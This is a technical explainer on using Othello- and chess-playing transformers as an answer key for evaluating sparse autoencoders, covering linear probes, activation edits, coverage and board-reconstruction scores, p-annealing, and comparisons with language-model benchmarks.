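# Othello and chess models as ground truth for evaluating sparse autoencoders

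## Why a model that plays Othello or chess can supply an answer key

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, in the hope of splitting them into parts a person can understand. The activations at each layer are a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties than it has numbers, so each property gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Properties represented this way are called features, and an SAE should recover their directions from the activations without labels.

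To evaluate a sparse autoencoder (SAE), we would need a list of the features it ought to find, and nobody has that list for a language model. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games instead. They trained SAEs on two small models, one that predicts Othello moves and one that predicts chess moves. A short program can work out the board position after every move, so they could check how much of it the SAEs had captured. This only works if the models represent the board in their activations. There is good evidence that they do, though researchers needed two attempts to interpret it correctly.

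### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In both board-game models, an activation vector $x$ has 512 numbers. The SAE's encoder multiplies it by a matrix, with an offset before and after, and applies ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The result is a longer list of numbers called latents, 4,096 or 8,192 of them in the board-game work, most of them zero. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up those directions, each weighted by how active its latent is.

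$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, so every active latent adds to the loss. Features appear nowhere in the formula, but researchers hope that if real activations are sums of a few feature directions, the reconstruction that minimizes the loss will use those same directions.

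Two standard measures follow from this setup. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. It is calculated as $(H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{zero}})/(H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{zero}})$, where $H$ is the model's prediction loss. A score of 1 means the replacement does no damage, and 0 means it does as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros. An SAE with a low L0 and a high loss recovered uses few latents per input and preserves most of the model's predictive performance.

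Reconstructing activations well is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 feature directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the right number of latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (one matched 3 of the 3,200). The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

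Explained variation and loss recovered differ slightly, but both measure reconstruction. An SAE can also reconstruct poorly even when its latents match the true features well. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger synthetic dataset with 16,384 features, and the SAE design whose latents matched the features best was poor at reconstruction. Proxies that assess the latents more directly can also be unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real language model while keeping some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values or close to them. An automated interpretability test gave these SAEs 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

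### Two models that learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square where it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

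*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained OthelloGPT, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), on the move lists of 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. OthelloGPT has 8 layers and a residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, of 512 numbers. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot account for this, because a second model, trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that OthelloGPT is less reliable late in the game, when the total probability it gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% by the 58th move.

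The chess model, ChessGPT, comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). It has the same 8 layers and width, but it was trained on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess, which it reads as plain text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Karvonen and colleagues report that it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, but the original paper gives 99.6% for this model and 99.8% for a 16-layer version. It scores 46% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which is roughly the level of a casual club player.

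Neither model receives the board as input. OthelloGPT isn't given the board's geometry either, because its 60 possible moves are arbitrary labels that don't indicate, for example, that C4 is next to B4. Tracking the position would make it easier for a network to predict legal moves, but that alone doesn't show that either model tracks it.

### Finding the board in the activations

The standard tool for this question is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. Li and colleagues trained probes on OthelloGPT's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network,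 reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of OthelloGPT never got below 25%. They concluded that the trained model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the second half of that conclusion by changing only the probes' labels. It labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white, and outperformed even the nonlinear probes.

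Suppose black opens at C5. It is now white's turn, so the black disc on C5 is "yours" to the player to move. White replies at E6, which flips a different disc. Now it is black's turn, and the disc on C5 is "mine". Its label has switched in the mine/yours coding but is still "black" in the black/white coding.

Suppose the activations contain a number $s$ for C5, equal to +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when $s \times t = +1$. A linear probe can add $s$ and $t$ in any proportion but cannot multiply them. Since a black disc that stays put has $s = +1$ after one move and $s = -1$ after the next, no fixed weight on $s$ helps much, and the probe can do little more than separate occupied squares from empty ones. A nonlinear probe can multiply $s$ and $t$. Nanda, who first reported the finding in *Actually,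 Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, guesses that the nonlinear probes succeeded this way. He also found that a linear probe trained only on one player's turns was nearly perfect, and that it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he reversed its output, as this explanation predicts.

The relative coding also suits the task because the rules for a legal move are the same for both colours, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They report accuracies of up to 99.5% with linear probes.

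The correction matters a good deal for SAEs because each latent corresponds to a single direction. An SAE has a fair chance of isolating a property that the model stores along a direction, but a much poorer chance if the property only emerges after multiplying two others. If the answer key had labeled pieces as black or white, SAEs would have scored lower because of an error in the key. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by taking activations only just before white's move, when "mine" always means white.

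### How much the moves give away

High probe accuracy can overstate how much of the board a model has computed. The list of moves determines the board completely, and even a crude summary of the list predicts much of it. A square that nobody has played on is empty, except for the centre four, and a disc that was just placed is probably still the colour of the player who placed it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such a summary predicts the board by training predictors that had no access to OthelloGPT. They received only simple facts about each square, such as whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago. Without computing any flips, they scored 80% on black/white/empty and 81% on mine/theirs/empty, where chance is 46%.

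| What the probe reads | Linear probe on OthelloGPT | Moves without flips | Share of the remaining gap that the linear probe closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 74.5% | 80% | none (it falls below) |
| Mine / theirs / empty | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

So the mine/theirs score is strong evidence that the model works out flips, but the linear black/white score is no evidence of this. A nonlinear probe for black and white also beat the summary, at 89%, but closed only 45% of the gap. Garg used fewer training positions than the original studies, so his probe accuracies are probably low. A rough rule for guessing flips could also raise the baseline. Neither adjustment seems likely to close a gap of almost 18 points.

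The evidence for chess comes from a weaker comparison. Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to choose among 13 options, the twelve kinds of piece or nothing, with separate sets of probes for white's and black's turns. Accuracy peaked at 99.1% after the sixth layer. The same kind of probe got 75.0% on an untrained network, so much of the task is easy. Chess notation usually names the piece and the square it lands on, so a baseline like Garg's would probably do well too, but Garg did not test a chess model.

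### Reading a property and changing it

Even a perfect probe shows only that the board can be read from the model's activations. Later layers might ignore that information. The board could be a by-product of some other calculation, or the probe could be computing part of the answer itself. Garg states explicitly that his method does not test whether a model uses what a probe can read. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change.

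Li and colleagues picked one disc in a position and adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe classified that disc as the other colour. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the model uses the board encoded in its activations, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board, so they counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, which used positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the training games cannot have contained those positions.

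The method was still open to doubt, because an optimiser that can move activations anywhere may push them into states that have little to do with how the model normally runs. Instead of optimising, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. This simple edit works as well as the optimiser, which is good evidence that the model uses the probe's directions.

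The chess edits are less precise. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations, again without changing the text. Before the edit, only 41% of the 8-layer model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the model kept trying to move it, and 90% were legal after it. In one position he plotted, deleting a pawn also blurred the model's representation of the other pawns, so the directions for different pieces are not cleanly separate.

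Othello results of this kind have held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and found the board layout in all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules, for instance by making trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and the mine/yours probes and the edits still worked.

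### Between invented data and natural language

Karvonen and colleagues place board-game models between invented data and natural language. With invented data, the answer key is complete because the researcher wrote it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) even builds the ideal SAE by hand, copying 4,096 of the true directions from *SynthSAEBench* straight into a decoder. But no network had to learn anything to produce the activations. They are sums of a few feature directions because the researcher made them that way, and real models may be messier. Natural language has the features that matter in practice, but nobody knows for certain what any of them are.

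OthelloGPT and ChessGPT are real trained transformers, and nobody designed how they store the game. But researchers do have a list of facts about the board, such as "a white knight is on f3", that code can check at every move and that probes and edits link to the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues use this list as the answer key for their two SAE scores, coverage and board reconstruction. The key is partial, and researchers dispute whether whole-board facts are the units OthelloGPT actually works with. ChessGPT also represents things that are not on the list. Karvonen found that a linear probe on its activations can tell weak players (rated below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050) with 89% accuracy, compared with 70% for a probe on an untrained network. A latent that tracked player strength would be a real discovery about the model, but it would earn no credit under a key made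 only of board positions.

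## Measuring how much of the board a sparse autoencoder finds

A few months before Karvonen's team published its scores, Robert Huben and colleagues tested an SAE against the Othello board, and it did badly. They trained their own OthelloGPT and then an SAE with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, "mine" or "yours", which makes 192 possible square states. Linear probes detected 180 of these well, all except the 12 for the four centre squares. Only 9 of those 180 states had an SAE latent that detected them well.

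"Well" here means an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a latent is more active on a random board with the property than on a random board without it, counting ties as half. A useless latent scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. All nine successful latents detected whether a square was empty, which requires no knowledge of flips. The best latent for detecting whose disc was on a square scored 0.86, on a corner, where discs never flip.

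Readers suggested trying earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights (Huben's SAE had used one shared set). These changes raised the count to 33 of 180. A weak model is probably not the main reason the count stayed low. The model had trained on only 640,000 games, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, far more than for the original OthelloGPT, but another team trained SAEs on Li and colleagues' original model and reported very similar results.

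One of Huben's latents suggests a different explanation. It failed the test for every square, but it was highly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. Its firing therefore reveals the contents of five squares, yet a count of single-square detectors leaves it out.

### From activations to two scores

Karvonen and colleagues designed one score for single-square detectors and another that also credits latents like this one. Both scores compare the latents with a list of yes-or-no facts about the board, called board-state properties. The chess list has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The Othello list has 128, one for each player's disc on each of the 64 squares. Neither list includes empty squares, so Huben's nine original successes would not have counted toward either score.

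For chess, the researchers chose a second list of facts that matter for strategy or legal moves, drawing partly on earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Twelve concern the whole position, such as whether the player to move is in check. The rest concern whether the opponent threatens each of the 64 squares and whether the player can legally move there. Othello has no such list because OthelloGPT was trained on random moves.

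A latent's activation is a number, so it needs a cutoff before it can answer a yes-or-no question. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the paper, Karvonen explains that the team recorded each latent's maximum activation over 256,000 tokens and tried ten cutoffs, from 0% to 90% of that maximum. With $f_i(x)$ for the activation of latent $i$ and $t$ for the cutoff, the detector is

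$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The detector's precision $P$ is the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall $R$ is the share of true cases it catches. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Coverage takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property $g$, and averages these over the list $G$:

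$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t}; g)$$

An SAE gets a coverage of 1 if it has a perfect detector for every property. Board reconstruction doesn't require a single latent to detect every instance of a property. On a first set of games, the researchers find, for each latent, every property it signals with a precision of at least 0.95, however rarely it fires. On a separate set of games, they mark a property as present whenever at least one of its high-precision latents is active. They calculate the F1 of the resulting board against the real one and average over positions. Cao and colleagues, who used the released scoring code, add that a latent must pass the precision test on at least 10 positions.

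The post follows one chess latent, number 172, through the first step on 1,000 games. When the latent is active at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop is on g4 79% of the time, so at the lowest cutoff it counts as a sign of the knight but not of the bishop. At a cutoff of half the latent's maximum activation, the bishop's figure rises to 98% and the latent counts as a sign of both. Karvonen took the idea partly from studies of chess experts, who remember realistic positions much better than randomly placed pieces and so may store patterns instead of single squares.

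An invented example shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose 1,000 boards have a knight on f3, and four latents divide them up. Each fires on 250 boards, of which 245 have the knight, and no two fire on the same board. Each latent then has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.245, so its F1 is 0.39, and that is what the knight contributes to coverage. Together the four latents raise 1,000 alarms, 980 of them right, and catch 980 of the 1,000 knights. The F1 of the combination is 0.98. (Huben's test would have missed these latents too, since each has an AUROC of only about 0.62.)

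A latent with a precision and recall of 0.90 would contribute 0.90 to coverage but nothing to reconstruction, because it falls short of the 0.95 cutoff. Karvonen acknowledges that the cutoff is arbitrary, and a different rule for reconstructing the board from the latents could give quite different scores.

### The main results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations taken after the sixth layer. The table shows the best scores for piece positions. The first row comes from SAEs trained on a model with the same architecture but random weights, and the last row comes from linear probes.

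| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Most of the board can be rebuilt from the latents, even though the best single latent for a typical piece and square is mediocre. The invented example shows the same pattern, and the researchers explain it the same way: many latents are precise signs of a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. This makes Huben's count of 33 square states out of 180 less surprising. It is compatible with a reconstruction score of 0.95 because the count is based on single latents, while the score is based on all of them together. The SAEs also differed in size and training. Karvonen's had four to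 eight times as many latents and trained on 300 million tokens, while Huben's trained on roughly 5 million positions, using each four times.

The gap between the SAE and probe scores is harder to interpret. For reconstruction, the probe shows that the information is available in the activations, so a lower score means that the SAE lost some of it or spread it over latents that are not precise enough to count. For coverage, a perfect SAE would not necessarily match the probe. If the model stores configurations, an SAE that reproduced them faithfully would score well below 1, as Karvonen points out in the post.

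### How much of the score comes free

Some facts about a chess position are easy to guess without following the game. Early on, most pieces are still on their starting squares, and the model's place in the transcript shows roughly how early it is. The researchers therefore leave any piece on its starting square out of the score. They tested the effect on an SAE trained on the output of ChessGPT's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Leaving out both those pieces and empty squares lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

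The random-weight model is a broader control. It has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on the characters in its input and their positions in the text, and an SAE can pick up that structure. On language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common SAE metrics often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. The board scores distinguish them clearly for piece positions, especially reconstruction, where the chess score falls from 0.85 for the trained model to 0.01 for the random one.

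For some strategy facts, latents score almost as well on the random-weight chess model as on the trained one. The best latent for "the player to move has a queen" has an F1 of 0.93 on the random-weight model and 0.96 on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such high scores on the random-weight model to correlations with the move number or with patterns in the notation. For example, queens tend to disappear as a game goes on, and castling has its own symbol.

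F1 can also be high for an uninformative detector if the property is common. A detector that is always on catches every true case, and its precision equals the share $b$ of boards where the property holds, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. If a property holds on 35% of boards, an always-on latent scores 0.52 while providing no information about the board. Reconstruction is less vulnerable to this problem, because an always-on latent fails the precision test unless the property holds on almost every board.

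Neither control shows that the SAE adds anything beyond the model's own neurons. Karvonen's released code, *SAE_BoardGameEval*, can score the neurons in a transformer layer's MLP block the same way it scores SAE latents. After submitting the paper, Karvonen tried the sixth layer's neurons as a baseline. He reported in the post that OthelloGPT's neurons had surprisingly good coverage and reconstruction, although SAEs did better. Part of what the SAEs recover could therefore already be read from single neurons, so the gap between the trained and random-weight rows overstates the SAE's own contribution.

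### Checks, forks and pins

The strategy facts differ so much in difficulty that their average means little, so the next table shows six of them separately. En passant is a pawn capture that is possible only immediately after the opponent advances a pawn two squares. A fork is an attack on two valuable pieces at once, and a pinned piece cannot move without exposing its own king.

| Property | Linear probe | Coverage: trained / random | Reconstruction: trained / random |
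|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| En passant is available | 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.00 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.00 |

The perfect score for check is less impressive than it seems, because chess notation puts a "+" after any move that gives check and the model can get the answer directly from the text. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* tested what happens when the "+" is missing. Almost none of the latents that predict check well were active, and the model had almost a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that ignored the check. Forcing the latents to be active made a king move much more likely, so they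 do affect the model's behaviour. But they seem to depend mainly on the "+", and much less on the position of the pieces.

The random-weight control did not reveal this. The "+" appears a few characters before the point where Karvonen's team reads the activations, and even a linear probe on the random-weight model scored 0.00 for check. A trained model presumably learns to carry the symbol forward. A large gap between trained and random weights can therefore arise because the trained model retains a useful character, without computing anything from the board.

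A reconstruction score of 0.13 for forks would be a serious failure if ChessGPT clearly represented them, but even the probe, which learns from labels, reaches only 0.68. The probe scores below 0.95 for 6 of the 15 kinds of property tested, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that the model does not represent those six linearly. It may not represent some of them at all, and they say that only further experiments could tell. An SAE shouldn't be penalized for missing a property the model doesn't represent, so the low scores for forks and pins are weak evidence against SAEs.

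"Can give check" is better evidence. The probe reaches 0.93, so most of the information is available along a single direction, but reconstruction is only 0.27. Coverage is 0.54, barely above the random-weight model's 0.52. The SAEs find en passant almost as well as the probe does, even though it is rare and depends on both the last move and the position, so rarity and complexity alone don't explain such failures.

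### Two discrepancies in the published figures

The paper gives two sets of scores for the chess board. In the main table, the trained model has a coverage of 0.48 and a reconstruction score of 0.85, but the appendix that lists the strategy facts gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the same piece positions. Both sets are the best SAE scores after the sixth layer, and the paper does not explain the difference. The scores for the probe and the random-weight model are the same in both places, which makes a general change in the scoring method less likely. Karvonen repeats the 0.85 in the post. Reconstruction is well above coverage in both sets, but it falls short of the probe's score by 0.13 in the main table and 0.31 in the appendix, so any claim about how much of the chess board SAEs miss is quite uncertain.

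The second discrepancy, reported by Cao and colleagues, is that the released Othello scoring code excludes the 64 empty-square properties but still divides the coverage total by 192. Only 128 properties can contribute, so even a perfect SAE would score $128/192 = 0.667$. The formula in the original paper divides by the number of properties in the list, which is 128, so a perfect SAE would score 1.

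It is unclear which divisor produced the published 0.52. The linear probe's 0.99 in the same column can't have used a divisor of 192, which limits scores to 0.667, but the team may have scored the probes separately. A sweep by Cao and colleagues suggests that the published SAE scores did use 192. The sweep used that divisor and included SAEs released by Karvonen's team, and its highest score was near 0.5. If the published 0.52 had used 128, the original SAEs should have reached only about 0.35 in the sweep, though some of the SAEs in it were new and could have done better.

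The random-weight score allows another rough check. Averaged over a game, an Othello board has about 34 discs, so a given square holds a given player's disc on roughly 27% of boards. A latent that is always on would then have an average F1 of about 0.4. Dividing by 192 instead of 128 lowers that to 0.27, the published figure for the random-weight model. This is only suggestive, because nobody has reported whether the best SAE on that model had a latent that was nearly always on.

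If the larger divisor was used throughout, the corrected Othello coverage is 0.78 for the trained model and about 0.41 for the random-weight model. Single latents would then match Othello squares much better than the scores in the main table indicate, and the gap between SAE and probe would shrink from 0.47 to 0.21. Comparisons between SAEs on Othello would not change, because the error scales all their coverage scores by the same factor.

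## Do the scores rank training methods, and do the rankings hold for language models?

Uncertainty about the absolute scores matters less when researchers only want to rank training methods. Karvonen and colleagues used coverage and board reconstruction to compare p-annealing, a training method they introduced in the same paper, with existing methods. The comparison is useful to people who study language models only if the ranking also holds for those models.

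### How p-annealing works

An SAE trained with the usual loss tends to make its latents' activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a latent's activation $f$ should be 1, the loss uses squared error, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$, which is lowest at $f = 0.9$. Lowering the activation slightly below 1 adds almost nothing to the error but reduces the penalty in direct proportion. The board-game SAEs use unsquared error, which also causes shrinkage whenever the rest of the reconstruction is imperfect.

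Ideally, training would penalize the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. But a count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. p-annealing starts with the sum and moves gradually towards the count. At training step $s$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every positive activation contributes close to 1, whatever its size, so the total approaches the number of active latents. The table compares two sets of activations that both add up to 4.

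| $p$ | Penalty on (4, 0, 0, 0) | Penalty on (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 4 |

The ordinary penalty is the same for both, while a lower $p$ penalizes the sparser one much less. A lower $p$ should also reduce shrinkage. At $p = 0.2$, the downward pressure on an activation of 0.1 is about 19 times the pressure on an activation of 4, so training pushes weak activations to zero and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged.

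Training with a low $p$ from the start can get stuck, as the team saw in early experiments, because the penalty then has many local minima. They therefore kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2.

Changing $p$ also changes the overall size of the penalty. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 when $p$ is 1 but 0.63 when $p$ is 0.2. With a constant $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$. The team fixed this by rescaling $\lambda$ at every change, using the activations $x_j$ from the most recent batches:

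$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum_j \sum_i f_i(x_j)^{p_s}}{\sum_j \sum_i f_i(x_j)^{p_{s+1}}}$$

If a small drop in $p$ would raise the total penalty on those activations by 1%, $\lambda$ falls by about 1% to compensate.

The main competing method was the Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. One part of its encoder determines which latents are active, and another determines how active they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part, so it doesn't directly shrink the activations used in the reconstruction.

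### Training methods and sizes on the board scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs per game, using standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, at many penalty strengths and in two sizes. Standard SAEs with p-annealing consistently did better than those with the ordinary penalty on coverage and on the older measures. Their coverage was similar to that of Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per forward pass. P-annealing and gating also reduced shrinkage by similar amounts.

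The paper is somewhat inconsistent about this tie. It describes the two methods' coverage as comparable in one passage, but reports clear improvements on the board scores from p-annealing in another. On chess, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered. The paper shows the results in scatter plots and gives no average difference between the methods, so a rough tie is the safest reading.

The board scores disagreed more with the older measures when comparing SAEs of different sizes. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on coverage and reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, but L0 and loss recovered showed no difference. The team had expected larger SAEs to be better because they have more capacity, and took the result as a sign that the board scores detect real improvements.

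Part of this gain may come from the larger number of latents rather than from better training. Doubling the number of candidate latents tends to raise coverage even if the typical latent is no better, and extra high-precision latents can fill gaps in the reconstructed board. Scoring a random half of each larger SAE's latents would help separate the two effects, but the team doesn't report such a test.

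The old and new measures agree on the choice of L0. Both board scores were highest around the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where adding more active latents begins to improve the reconstruction only slightly. Researchers already favoured SAEs from this region, and the team also found the latents in these SAEs the easiest to interpret by hand.

### Later comparisons on the same games

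A large SAE may have a latent for words beginning with E that doesn't activate on "Elephant" because a separate elephant latent already covers that word. This is called absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent it by nesting SAEs inside one another. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. The early latents therefore have to cover general properties, while the later ones can specialize.

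The Matryoshka SAE worked well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. It needed one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

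The advantage disappeared on ChessGPT, where Bussmann and colleagues, including Karvonen, found no significant difference on either board score between Matryoshka SAEs and the ReLU, p-annealed, Gated and TopK designs. All performed similarly up to an L0 of about 150, and Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse above that. The researchers suggest that the model's width is partly responsible. ChessGPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents equal 29% of its width. Gemma's have 2,304, so even the highest L0 in their main experiments, 320, equals 14%.

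This could explain the drop above 150, but not the tie below 150. The tie is somewhat surprising, because absorption should lower coverage in chess too. If a latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" sometimes fires in place of a latent for the knight alone, the knight latent's recall falls. Either absorption isn't a major cause of low coverage in ChessGPT, or the nested design didn't reduce it there.

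In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used chess coverage to design a more interpretable model without an SAE. They scored the neurons in the sixth layer's MLP block in chess models of different widths. The widest model's neurons had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE trained on a narrower model, with a similar total number of parameters. But there were 8,192 neurons and only 4,096 SAE latents, so the neurons had twice as many chances to match each property.

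The same problem affects the group's main design, MoE-X, which splits the MLP block into eight parts, called experts, and uses two for each token. It scored 0.43 on coverage and 0.84 on reconstruction, while an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters scored 0.36 and 0.61. But MoE-X had 16,384 neurons available across all its experts, compared with 4,096 in the ordinary model.

Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT. The default settings for these types gave L0s from 33 to 1,808, so the team chose one SAE of each type with an L0 between 184 and 260. All eight had 8,192 latents, but their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so SAEs with the same size and a similar L0 can capture very different amounts of the board.

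The team then used the SAEs for a task that the board scores don't measure. They replaced one move in each game with an illegal one and tried to detect it from unusually small changes in the latents between moves. Gated SAEs did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the model's raw activations. The team doesn't compare the ranking on this task with the ranking on board reconstruction, which would show whether the board score predicts usefulness for the task.

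These results are weak evidence about which training method is best. The comparison includes only one SAE of each type. Five of the SAEs came from Karvonen's released collection and were trained on raw activations, while Cao's team trained the other three on rescaled activations. A difference between two types could therefore come from the set-up rather than the training method.

### Comparing the rankings with language models

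Karvonen and colleagues warn that their scores apply only to chess and Othello and may not generalize to other domains or models. The scores can't be calculated for a language model. A year later, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used eight tests to evaluate more than 200 SAEs on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs covered seven designs and had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents each.

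Some of the tests resemble coverage. In sparse probing, researchers pick the latent most related to a labeled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and measure how well it classifies new examples. Another test measures absorption for first letters. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL, researchers remove or change latents to see whether they can alter one concept without affecting the rest. The remaining tests measure loss recovered, the removal of dangerous biology knowledge, and how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description of it.

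This makes an informal comparison possible:

| Comparison | Board games | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| p-annealing against the standard penalty | p-annealing better | p-annealing better on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL |
| p-annealing against Gated | Similar coverage; Gated has higher loss recovered on chess | Gated has higher loss recovered; p-annealing better on absorption |
| More latents | Better on both board scores | Better loss recovered and descriptions; usually worse absorption and SCR |
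| Matryoshka against other designs | No clear difference | Matryoshka best on five of eight tests |

The results for p-annealing hold fairly well for language models. It beats the standard penalty in both settings, and neither it nor the Gated design is better at everything. But the standard SAE is a weak baseline on Gemma, where all the other designs beat it on the same four tests, so agreement on this point is only weak evidence that the board scores can tell good methods apart.

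The board-game rankings hold up less well for size and for Matryoshka SAEs. The board scores favor larger SAEs and give no reason to choose the Matryoshka design. On Gemma, larger SAEs of most designs separate concepts less cleanly, which *SAEBench* attributes to general latents splitting into narrow ones. However, the sizes tested barely overlap. The board-game SAEs had at most 8,192 latents, and the differences between designs on Gemma are clearest at 65,000.

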